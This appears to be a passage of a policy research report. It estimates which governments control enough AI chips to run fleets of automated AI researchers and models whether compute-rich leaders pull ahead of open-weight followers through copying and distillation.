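Control of Stargate UAE, a data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi, is split between the UAE and the United States. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* names G42, a company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, as the likely owner of the chips. But OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data centre, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), published on the UAE president's website. Replacement chips are American and subject to US export rules. The Emirati government could turn off the electricity, but it couldn't start 10,000 automated AI researchers there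 unless the American operators agreed or it seized the machines.

A project would stop at once if it lost its operator, but losing the supply of replacement chips would affect it gradually. If a government can't buy new chips while the world's computing power keeps tripling every year, as it did in 2025, its share of the total falls to a third of its starting level after one year and a ninth after two. This would have little effect on a research project lasting a few months.

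### The Gulf states

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have announced some of the largest programmes, but most of the chips aren't running yet. On 18 November, Epoch AI listed no operating chips at Stargate UAE. It expected the first 253,000 H100-equivalents in December and about 2 million in early 2028. The first batch would equal about 100,000 modern chips (GB200s or similar), well within the 20,000 to 240,000 that a large fleet needs. The December date is uncertain, because Epoch AI's latest satellite image was a year old and a similar data centre in Ajman was more than a year behind schedule.

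The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters article, reports that Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran's armed forces later named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The first phase is going ahead, but the rest of the planned 5-gigawatt campus will probably be spread over several sites, some of them underground. Splitting up the campus would hinder large training experiments more than it would hinder running many automated AI researchers.

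The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 in the UAE and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each. That is enough to run a large fleet of automated AI researchers under the low estimate, but only about a seventh of what the fleet needs under the high estimate. Both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls for the department to publish these requirements. Until they are published, outsiders can't tell whether they would allow either company to run AI researchers for its government.

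In July, the United States relaxed the rules for the UAE, which had agreed to cut its AI ties with China. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, can import advanced chips without a licence. G42 and another Emirati company, Core42, can do so only until 6 April 2027, unless they have become American companies or won a new approval by then. The agencies' exemption doesn't cover state-owned corporations or contractors, and every end user of the chips must be on the approved list. An Emirati ministry could therefore legally buy chips for its own fleet, but it couldn't pass them to an unapproved contractor to run.

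Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* reports that the first chips under the 2025 US-UAE agreement arrived in May 2026. The agreement reportedly allowed 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. At that rate, G42 could buy enough chips for a large fleet, at the low estimate, in about ten weeks if Nvidia could deliver them.

Saudi Arabia has some computing capacity running. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in August that Humain was serving customers in the kingdom and abroad with AMD's MI355X chips. Humain's largest plan, for up to 600,000 GB300s, has only been announced. A smaller expansion of 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 Nvidia chips, was due to begin in the last quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026).

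Much of this capacity is for foreign customers. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) says that 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an unnamed US customer. By this report's calculation, the remaining 34 would power about 11,000 chips, more than enough for a medium fleet. The first customer for Humain's planned campus at Neom, the cloud company Nebius, is also foreign (Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*, 2026).

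### Public supercomputers in Europe and Japan

Several other governments already have working machines, run by national laboratories or universities. Air Street Press notes that these are the easiest clusters to count, because their operators publish exact figures. The table lists the largest public AI machine in each of five countries. The last two columns are this report's calculations, in which one modern chip equals 2.5 H100-class chips.

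| Country | Machine | Chips operating | Equivalent in modern chips | Share that 10,000 copies would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | JUPITER | 23,536 GH200s | 9,400 | 2–25% |
| Switzerland | Alps | 10,752 GH200s | 4,300 | 5–56% |
| Japan | ABCI 3.0 | 6,128 H200s | 2,450 | 8–98% |
| United Kingdom | Isambard-AI | 5,448 GH200s | 2,200 | 9% to more than all |
| France | Jean Zay | 1,456 H100s | 580 | 34% to more than all |

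All these chips are from the generation before Blackwell, and the AA-AgentPerf test suggests they may run far fewer copies than the conversion implies. The test measured 1.4 agents per H200. At that rate, JUPITER would run about 33,000 agents, Alps 15,000, ABCI 8,600 and Isambard-AI 7,600, and only Germany and Switzerland could run a whole medium fleet on one public machine.

The older chips are less of a handicap for experiments. If JUPITER did nothing else, it could finish a full-size training run of 10²⁶ operations in about six and a half months, and an experiment at 1% of that size in two days. Isambard-AI would need more than two years for the full run. These times are this report's calculations, based on the 112 million H100-hours estimated earlier.

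Governments can also seek access to privately owned chips in their own countries. France's public machine is tiny compared with Mistral's 13,800 GB300s. Chatham House, a London research institute, describes three tiers of computing in Britain's AI plan: public, private but located in the UK, and foreign through partners. It considers a fully home-grown British system unrealistic. The government can schedule work directly on the public tier, but it needs a contract or emergency powers to do so on the other two.

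### Programmes that are mostly plans

The European Union already supports public centres called AI factories, including JUPITER, and now wants up to seven much larger "gigafactories". EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and its members buy supercomputers, requires each gigafactory to eventually have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factory (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). With JUPITER as the benchmark, that minimum is about 71,000 to 94,000 processors per site. If the processors were modern, each site could run a large fleet at the low estimate.

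None of the EU's planned AI gigafactories exists yet, and EuroHPC has not chosen the builders. Bids for the larger sites were due on 3 December 2026, and bids for the medium-sized ones are due on 4 February 2027. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports that sites should open within 18 months of signing contracts, so late 2028 is a reasonable guess for their opening. Private consortia will build and operate the sites, and governments will buy computing time on them. The European Commission has signed letters of intent on chip supply with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, all American companies, so Europe would not control the supply of replacement chips.

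South Korea plans to install 260,000 Blackwell chips. Most are for companies such as Samsung, Hyundai and Naver, with about 50,000 for the government's own programmes. The known working clusters, at Naver and SK Telecom, have only about 5,000 between them. But South Korea has some bargaining power that others lack in getting replacement chips. As *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes, Samsung and SK Hynix supply memory for AI systems, and Nvidia can't easily do without them.

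India has 11 projects in the CNAS count, more than any other country. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the budget of its main programme, the IndiaAI Mission, at over 103 billion rupees, a little more than $1 billion. The mission mostly pays private providers to offer cheap access to their chips. In 2025 officials counted about 38,000 of these chips, of various types. Even if all were as fast as an H100, they would equal about 15,000 modern chips, fewer than a large fleet needs.

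Japan's approach is narrower. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) classes it as a "selective fallback", in which Japan develops domestic models and computing for particular purposes but still depends on global supply chains. Canada set aside C$2 billion for AI computing in December 2024, mostly for facilities that still had to be built. By this report's rough estimate, Canada's public research clusters have one or two thousand H100s in total, equal to 400 to 800 modern chips.

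The next table compares the main programmes other than the existing supercomputers. The last column is a judgement about what computing power a government could use for its own research without seizing any.

| Programme | Operating in late 2026 | Announced | Operator | Main users | Share open to redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | none on 18 November | 2 million H100-equivalents by 2028 | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI | close to none |
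| Humain, Saudi Arabia | some AMD systems | up to 600,000 GB300s | Humain | Saudi and foreign customers | about 40% of the 84-megawatt expansion |
| EU gigafactories | none | up to seven sites | private consortia | researchers, public bodies, companies | the hours governments buy |
| South Korea | about 5,000 chips known | 260,000 Blackwell chips | mostly companies | companies and public programmes | about a fifth of the announced chips |
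| IndiaAI Mission | up to 38,000 mixed chips | further clusters | private providers | start-ups and researchers | the hours the state subsidises |

### What stands in the way of a research fleet

Universities and companies already have claims on most public machines. EuroHPC and Germany share JUPITER's time, so researchers across Europe would notice if the German government took a quarter of it for AI agents. A small share is much easier to find. At the low estimate, a medium fleet needs 2% of JUPITER or 9% of Isambard-AI, and agents can run on chips that other users leave idle.

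Export licences restrict governments that depend on US goodwill. Morrison Foerster explains that since November, exporters have again needed a licence to send advanced chips to three groups of countries, one of which includes Saudi Arabia. A government that broke the terms would keep the chips it had but lose the next delivery. Exporters don't currently need a licence to supply allies such as Germany and Japan, though that could change. Tom's Hardware reports that a draft US rule would have tied licences to planned computing capacity and treated up to 1,000 GB300s as a modest shipment. The draft's lowest tier would have allowed a medium fleet at the low estimate but not at the high one. The draft disappeared from the government's tracking system in March 2026.

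Electricity matters for large fleets but hardly at all for medium ones. Humain's plan works out at about 320 chips per megawatt. At that ratio, a medium fleet needs at most 7.5 megawatts and a large one needs 62 to 750. In November, a Saudi state fund lent Humain up to $293 million for chips and up to $373 million for grid connections (Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs*, 2026). The chips would use about 25 megawatts, but the connections could carry a gigawatt. The UAE's full campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole country currently does (Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026).

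National programmes may run short of researchers before they run short of chips. The typical OpenAI researcher was running four agents in parallel in August, and at that ratio a medium fleet would need 2,500 people to direct it. Agents will need less supervision as they improve, but even if each person directed 100 agents, the fleet would need 100 good AI researchers. Few governments employ that many, and they would have to compete for them with companies that pay far more.

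A government also needs a model, and open weights make the most difference here. CNAS found that most national model projects with a known base are fine-tuned versions of foreign open-weight models. Governments have trained about 40% of their models from scratch, but roughly two-thirds of those have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. None of the models trained from scratch is close to doing AI research. Germany or Japan would have to choose between an open-weight model and a service that an American company or the US government could withdraw.

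### Counting the states

The table counts governments, other than those of the United States and China, that have enough working chips under public control or long-term public contract to meet each threshold. Canada and the five countries in the supercomputer table pass the lowest threshold. So do Italy, with Leonardo, and Spain, with MareNostrum 5, both of which Air Street Press also lists.

| Fleet of Kimi K2.6 copies | Modern chips needed | States clearly above the line | Plausible range |
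|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, low estimate | 200 | 8 | 12 to 25 |
| 10,000, high estimate | 2,400 | 3 (Germany, Switzerland, Japan) | 3 to 8 |
| 1,000,000, low estimate | 20,000 | 0 | 0 to 2 |
| 1,000,000, high estimate | 240,000 | 0 | 0 |

The ranges are this report's judgements. They allow for uncounted machines in countries such as Taiwan, Sweden and Denmark, and for the difficulty of counting working chips in the Gulf states. The UAE could enter the third row within weeks if Stargate UAE opens on time, but only if the count includes chips that OpenAI operates.

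The counts also assume that a government can use the whole machine. If it can use only half, only Germany clearly passes the 2,400-chip threshold. If it can use only a tenth, Germany, Switzerland, Japan and Britain still pass the 200-chip threshold, but France, Italy, Spain and Canada no longer do. So a dozen or more states could probably run a modest research fleet on an efficient open-weight model, but none outside the two largest powers could run a million copies on chips it clearly controls. With a larger model such as Kimi K3, most of them could not run even the medium fleet.

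### China and the United States

The United States controls 75% of the world's AI computing power and China 15%, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies own most of this computing power. When Epoch AI counts chips as Chinese, it doesn't mean that the Chinese government owns them.

Beijing has more influence over its companies than most governments do, so the national total is still relevant. By this report's calculation, a large fleet would take 2% to 21% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated, or 3% to about a third if the chips in other countries were out of reach. The government could ask one company for the chips at the low estimate, but at the high estimate it would have to take them from several, and each would lose computing power it needs for its own models. These companies also release most of the strong open-weight models, so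 a crash programme by the state could slow the developers it relied on.

China's weak point is its supply of replacement chips. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*). Imports could help. CNAS (2026) calculated in January that a new US rule could let China buy as many as 2.3 million H200s, about twice what its own factories could make that year. That figure is the limit on permitted sales, and actual deliveries could be far lower.

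The US government owns several very large supercomputers. El Capitan, which simulates nuclear weapons, has about 44,500 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. Together they equal about 18,000 modern chips, and adding the older Frontier and Aurora probably takes the government past 20,000, the low estimate for a large fleet. Two systems planned for Argonne National Laboratory, Solstice and Equinox, will have 110,000 chips between them, but Air Street Press still listed them as announced but unfinished in July. The government can also buy research from American laboratories, so a shortage of its own chips would limit it less than it would limit another government.

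The American Genesis Mission is the closest to a national programme with the declared aim of automating research. The executive order that launched it in November 2025 told the Department of Energy to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research work. The mission focuses on fields such as biotechnology, critical materials and nuclear energy, and improving AI is not its main purpose. The EU's call for gigafactories mentions "AI-driven automation" to improve how models train and run, which is a small part of AI research. The stated aim of most other programmes is to give scientists and companies access to computing power. However, a government that wanted many automated AI researchers might not announce it.

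### Whether middle powers should pool their chips

Governments that can't afford a large fleet could build one together. The EU's gigafactories are the most advanced attempt, and eighteen member states are taking part in the joint purchase of computing time (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform). The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European physics laboratory. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, estimates that an ambitious European strategy would reduce the US share of the world's computing power by about 9 percentage points and China's by 1.5. It assumes that chip makers already produce nearly all they can, so Europe could get more chips only if others got fewer.

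Pooling all five supercomputers in the earlier table would provide the equivalent of about 18,900 modern chips, just short of the low estimate for a large fleet, and no government would hand over its entire machine. But if CSET's 10% share for the rest of the world applies to the total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents in March 2026, those countries together had about 800,000 modern chips, more than three times the high estimate for a large fleet. Private companies own most of those chips, so an alliance would have to pay for them or persuade their owners to provide them.

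For running automated AI researchers, sharing results may be almost as good as sharing chips. If four countries had equal fleets of chips and the parallelisation exponent λ were 0.5, one combined fleet would do twice as much useful research as any of the four alone. The separate fleets could together do about as much as the combined one if the countries divided up the problems and exchanged findings quickly. Experiments provide a stronger reason to share a site, because a large training run needs its chips in one place. A gigafactory with 71,000 H100-class chips could finish a full-size run in about two months, compared with six and a half months on JUPITER.

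Joint projects are slow, however. EuroHPC postponed the deadline for the medium-sized gigafactories so that member states could finish national budget procedures. A working site will probably take more than two years from the July 2026 call, about four times the half-year capability lag. Members would also have to agree on who gets computing time during a crisis and whether every country sees every result, which is harder if the research has military uses.

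A shared site would also need chips from the same American suppliers as separate national sites, so a single refusal by Washington to allow their sale would affect every member. CNAS argues that the United States should discourage such projects from bypassing American technology by making access to it more predictable. If it did, many middle powers would have less reason to pool their computing power. An open-weight model that could do AI research would give them more reason to pool, because each country would already have the model and would lack only the chips.

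## Whether near-equal models still leave a few actors ahead

When a developer publishes the weights of a model that can do AI research, everyone who downloads them has equally good AI researchers. How fast each holder can then improve the model depends on how many copies and experiments it can run. A holder that progresses more slowly will soon have a worse model than the others, unless it can copy what they find.

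*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower in AI development and measures the distance between them in two ways. The capability gap is the difference in their abilities. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, so the capability lag of open-weight models is a calendar lag. If the leader speeds up, each month of calendar lag corresponds to a larger capability gap.

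### A year with 100 times the chips

Suppose a leader and a follower start with the same model, and the leader has 100 times as many chips. AI systems do all the research, and its speed depends on fleet size to the power λ, the parallelisation exponent. Chan and colleagues use a growth equation that also allows for ideas getting harder to find. With the number of chips written out, it is:

improvement in *A* per month = *c* × chips^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

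*A* is the quality of the software, *c* is a constant, and a higher β means that new ideas get harder to find at a faster rate. *A* also affects how fast research goes, because better software lets the same chips do more research.

As in Tadepalli's model, the leader goes through the same stages 100^λ times as fast as the follower, so after *t* months the follower is *t* × (1 − 1 ÷ 100^λ) months behind. The table gives this report's calculations.

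| λ | Lag after 3 months | Lag after 6 months | Lag after 12 months | Lag after 12 months, with copying after 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.2 months | 4.5 months | 9.0 months | 4 months |
| 0.5 | 2.7 months | 5.4 months | 10.8 months | 4 months |
| 0.7 | 2.9 months | 5.8 months | 11.5 months | 4 months |

Without copying, the models stop being nearly equal within weeks. Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.4 in their illustration. That value is far above most estimates and would make the leader about 630 times as fast.

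The last column assumes that the follower gets each of the leader's results four months late. The follower's lag then stops growing at four months, and its own research makes little difference. Four months of the follower's research achieves as much as one month of the leader's if λ is 0.3, and as much as about five days if λ is 0.7.

A capability gap can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. Chan and colleagues assume that better software currently doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. At that pace, a developer with a four-month lead trains 1.9 times as efficiently. They calculate that full automation could make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half, if nothing else held it back. At that faster pace, the same four-month lead would make training about 470 times as efficient, by this report's calculation.

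If most new ideas are public, faster progress can also shorten the follower's lag in time, even as the gap in capability grows. Suppose the leader starts four months ahead, then works at ten times today's pace for a year, and the follower can use 90% of the new ideas. The leader makes 120 months of progress at today's pace and the follower makes 108. The capability gap grows from 4 to 16 months of progress at today's pace, but the leader now makes that much progress in 1.6 months, so the lag falls from four months to 1.6.

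### How fast followers have been copying

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, copying closes a fixed fraction δ of the capability gap each month. If both actors work at a steady pace, the gap settles at the size where copying offsets the leader's greater speed. By this report's calculation:

long-run lag in months = (1 − follower's pace ÷ leader's pace) ÷ δ

Here the follower's pace is what it would achieve without copying. We can use the record of open-weight models to estimate δ roughly. Some of their developers have a tenth of the leaders' computing power or less. With a λ of 0.5, a tenfold difference makes the leader's research 3.2 times as fast. Between October 2025 and May 2026, that would have added almost five months to the lag. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap widened only slightly in that time, with the measured lag going from three months to four.

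If a tenfold difference in chips leads to a long-run lag of four months, δ is about 17% a month. The table shows results for other values of δ, again with a λ of 0.5.

| Share of the gap that copying closes each month | Lag if the leader has 10 times the chips | Lag if the leader has 100 times the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 2.0 months | 2.6 months |
| 17% | 4.0 months | 5.3 months |
| 9% | 8 months | 11 months |
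| none | grows by 8 months a year | grows by 11 months a year |

Halving the rate of copying lengthens the lag more than multiplying the difference in chips by ten. At a copying rate of 17% a month, even an actor that did no research would stay within six months of the leader. The estimate comes from a single trend over a period when people did most of the research, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. But it suggests that a near-tie depends more on whether followers can keep copying than on how many chips they have.

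### Why the leaders could pull away

The leaders can run more copies of their models and more experiments, and they also use new models internally before releasing them, as Chan and colleagues point out. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Outsiders can't copy a model's answers until they have access to it, and a company that expects a large benefit from its newest model has a reason to delay that access.

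*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats AI developers as a network in which each improvement leads to others, at the same company and elsewhere. Closed laboratories build heavily on their own improvements and exchange little with other developers, so they keep most of the benefit.

More exchange between companies spreads the benefit and can also increase total progress. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.8 further improvements at the same company, so that progress at each would fade if it worked alone. If each improvement also leads to 0.3 at the other company, it leads to 1.1 further improvements in total, and progress sustains itself, by this report's calculation. Several small laboratories that publish everything might therefore sustain progress that none could sustain alone, though the leaders can read their papers without sharing anything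 in return.

Evidence from past models also suggests that large compute budgets give an advantage. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For the best models, training compute explained 80–90% of performance. The compute used to train the top model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while methods shared across the field improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. By this report's calculation from the paper's main regression, if a model scored 50% on the paper's benchmark, one trained with 100 times the compute and equally good methods would score about 83%.

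The study leaves out reasoning models and relies on outside estimates of the compute behind many closed ones, though scale was still the main factor when the researchers removed those estimates. It also found large differences in skill, with some developers of smaller models getting up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. Below the frontier, better methods cut the compute major developers needed for a modest score by a factor of 50.

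The leaders can also use their income to buy more chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the leader grew at that rate and the follower bought nothing, a hundredfold difference in compute would become 250-fold after one year and 625-fold after two. The leader can sustain this growth only while customers pay for it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that the difference may shrink if revenue stops keeping up with spending on compute.

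If customers switch to open-weight models, the leading companies will have less money for chips. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had taken Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion.

### Three ways to catch up

In April 2026, Epoch AI assessed whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could keep up with them by finding new methods faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each approach closes the gap only if it helps developers with less computing power more than it helps the leaders.

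Epoch AI doubts that poorer developers find new methods faster. Leading developers can test more ideas, and some methods work better in larger models. Google and OpenAI produced the modern language model, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size, and the first reasoning models. A shortage of chips does push poorer developers to be efficient, and DeepSeek has produced well-known methods that save compute. Leaders may also avoid risky ideas because a failed training run costs them more.

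Copying methods has worked better. A small academic team came fairly close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with little public information. The team's system scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other developers built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Knowing that it could be done probably helped in both cases. But the leaders copy too, especially from developers that publish their work, so copying favours poorer developers less than it might seem.

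#### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Epoch AI thinks the third way, a form of distillation, helps most. It takes little data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to pass on abilities from its R1 model to several smaller ones. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5%, a smaller model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

How much compute this saves depends on the test. The R1 copies needed several times less pre-training compute on the science questions and more than a hundred times less on a mathematics test. This difference suggests that the method transfers some narrow skills much better than general ability. Across a broader range of tests, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the reasons. Human judges preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the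 much smaller GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, though the small model did considerably worse on some benchmarks.

From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows the gap several-fold. It concludes that a tenfold gap is probably too large to close, although it doesn't rule out a breakthrough. By this report's calculation, a fivefold saving would turn a tenfold disadvantage in training into a twofold one, and a hundredfold disadvantage into a twentyfold one.

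Developers seem to think distillation is worth the effort. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic argues that the three companies' rapid progress depends in significant part on such copying. It has an interest in that conclusion because it supports export controls and sells Claude.

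If Anthropic is right, followers can stay close only while the leaders sell access to their best models. The copying would slow if the leaders got better at detecting it or offered their strongest models only to selected customers. Distillation can't replace all of a developer's own training, because models learn to reason partly by trial and error on many tasks.

Most holders of open weights wait for a company such as Moonshot or Z.ai to copy the leaders and publish the result, so they all fall behind if those companies fall behind or stop publishing. In April, Epoch AI noted that Alibaba kept its best models closed and that Meta had retreated from open releases, though Meta planned to publish versions of its new models eventually.

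### Reasons to expect the field to stay close

Leaders use many of their chips to serve customers, but this narrows their research lead only a little. At a λ of 0.5, a leader with 100 times the chips of a follower without customers would do research ten times as fast if it used all its chips for research. If it used half of them to serve customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, it would still do research about seven times as fast. The customers also pay for the leader's next chips.

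A more persuasive reason is that having chips has not guaranteed success. Amazon owns far more chips than Moonshot could rent, but Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was much further behind the best closed models at release than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had been. Mertens and colleagues also found that the efficiency of models from the same company could differ by a factor of more than 40. Automated research might reduce such differences in skill, since everyone with the same weights would have equally skilled AI researchers, and chips would then matter more than they do now.

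*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that models trained on small budgets will eventually catch up. It compares a developer that increases its training budget 3.6-fold every year with one that always spends $1,000. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms, and each further increase in compute reduces a model's prediction errors by less. The gap between their models therefore grows at first and later shrinks towards zero.

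The timing is less favourable to followers. By this report's calculation, the difference peaks after about 3.3 years under the paper's main assumptions, and after about ten years with an older estimate of the returns to compute. A race between automated laboratories could be over by then. The paper also makes an exception for competition, where a tiny difference in ability can decide who wins.

### Which outcomes need a large fleet

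Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three of the earlier paper's authors, now argue that convergence depends on the measure. They argue that small-budget models eventually catch up on measures with a maximum, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly, but that the leader can stay ahead permanently on many measures without one, such as the length of task a model can complete.

Two models can look close when measured on single steps and far apart when measured on long tasks. Suppose the leader's model gets each step of a task right 99.9% of the time and the follower's 99%, and any mistake ruins the task. By this report's calculation, the leader's model would succeed on a 500-step task 61% of the time and the follower's less than 1%.

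Chess has a natural limit of this kind. The best programs keep improving, but any cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion. A better program is therefore no use to someone who only wants to beat people, though it still helps someone who wants to win a tournament between programs.

The main advantage of a large fleet is that it can do more tasks, but Fogelson and colleagues leave open how the benefits change when an actor uses more inference for this purpose. The table gives this report's judgement on several outcomes.

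| Outcome | What decides it | Whether a large fleet matters |
|---|---|---|
| Having the best model | being ahead of every rival | yes, unless rivals can copy quickly |
| A decisive military lead | being far enough ahead of other states | yes |
| Attacking many targets while defenders respond | speed and number of attempts | yes |
| A useful algorithm that cheap experiments can test | finding it at all | somewhat, because more attempts help |
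| A good model for a country's own services | reaching a fixed standard | no, but a small fleet takes longer |
| One harmful result that needs few tasks | the model's ability passing a threshold | hardly |

A large fleet of model copies matters most when the reward goes to whoever is ahead, because even a small advantage can then be very valuable. For example, a government might give a whole contract to the developer of the best model. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in hacking. Having a nearly equal model gives other states little protection if one state can run 100 times as many copies for several months.

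The last row is Ord's exception for people who need only a few tasks done. Fogelson and colleagues note that, for some dangerous abilities, most of the harm becomes possible once a model passes a certain threshold. Someone with a few servers may then need only the weights. A shortage of chips can delay such a model, but once somebody publishes it, differences in fleet size offer little protection. Thousands of groups could therefore be able to do serious harm even if five companies lead AI research.

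### Evidence that would help decide

The most useful evidence would be how the capability lag changes as the leaders automate more of their research. If the lag on private tests grew from six months to a year while the automated share kept rising, the case for concentration would be much stronger. If it stayed at four to six months through another year or two of automation, copying would probably be keeping up.

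A longer lag could have other causes, such as the new US limits on renting chips to Chinese companies. Developers outside China, such as Amazon and Mistral, are a better test because the limits don't apply to them. If they also fell further behind, automation would be a more likely cause.

The usual measure of the lag could also miss the change. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was at the follower's level) from a forward-looking one (how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level). By this report's calculation, if the leader progresses twice as fast as the follower, a backward-looking gap of four months means a forward-looking gap of eight. The forward-looking gap is harder to measure because it is a forecast, but it shows more directly whether a follower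 can catch up.

Developers could help by reporting when they first used each new model internally and how well it performed then. A growing delay before release would favour concentration even if the gap between public models stayed the same. Evidence of how long important methods stay exclusive would also help. Rivals took months to match o1. If the next advance of that size went unmatched for a year, secrecy would be working better than it has so far.

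Trammell's proposed test, in which groups of agents of different sizes work on the same problem, could also measure how much a smaller group gains by copying a larger group's results. Someone with a few thousand chips could run it with groups of 100 and 10,000 copies of the same open-weight model, giving each group experiment compute in proportion to its size. Repeating the test, but giving the smaller group the larger one's results every few weeks, would show how much of the lead copying removes.
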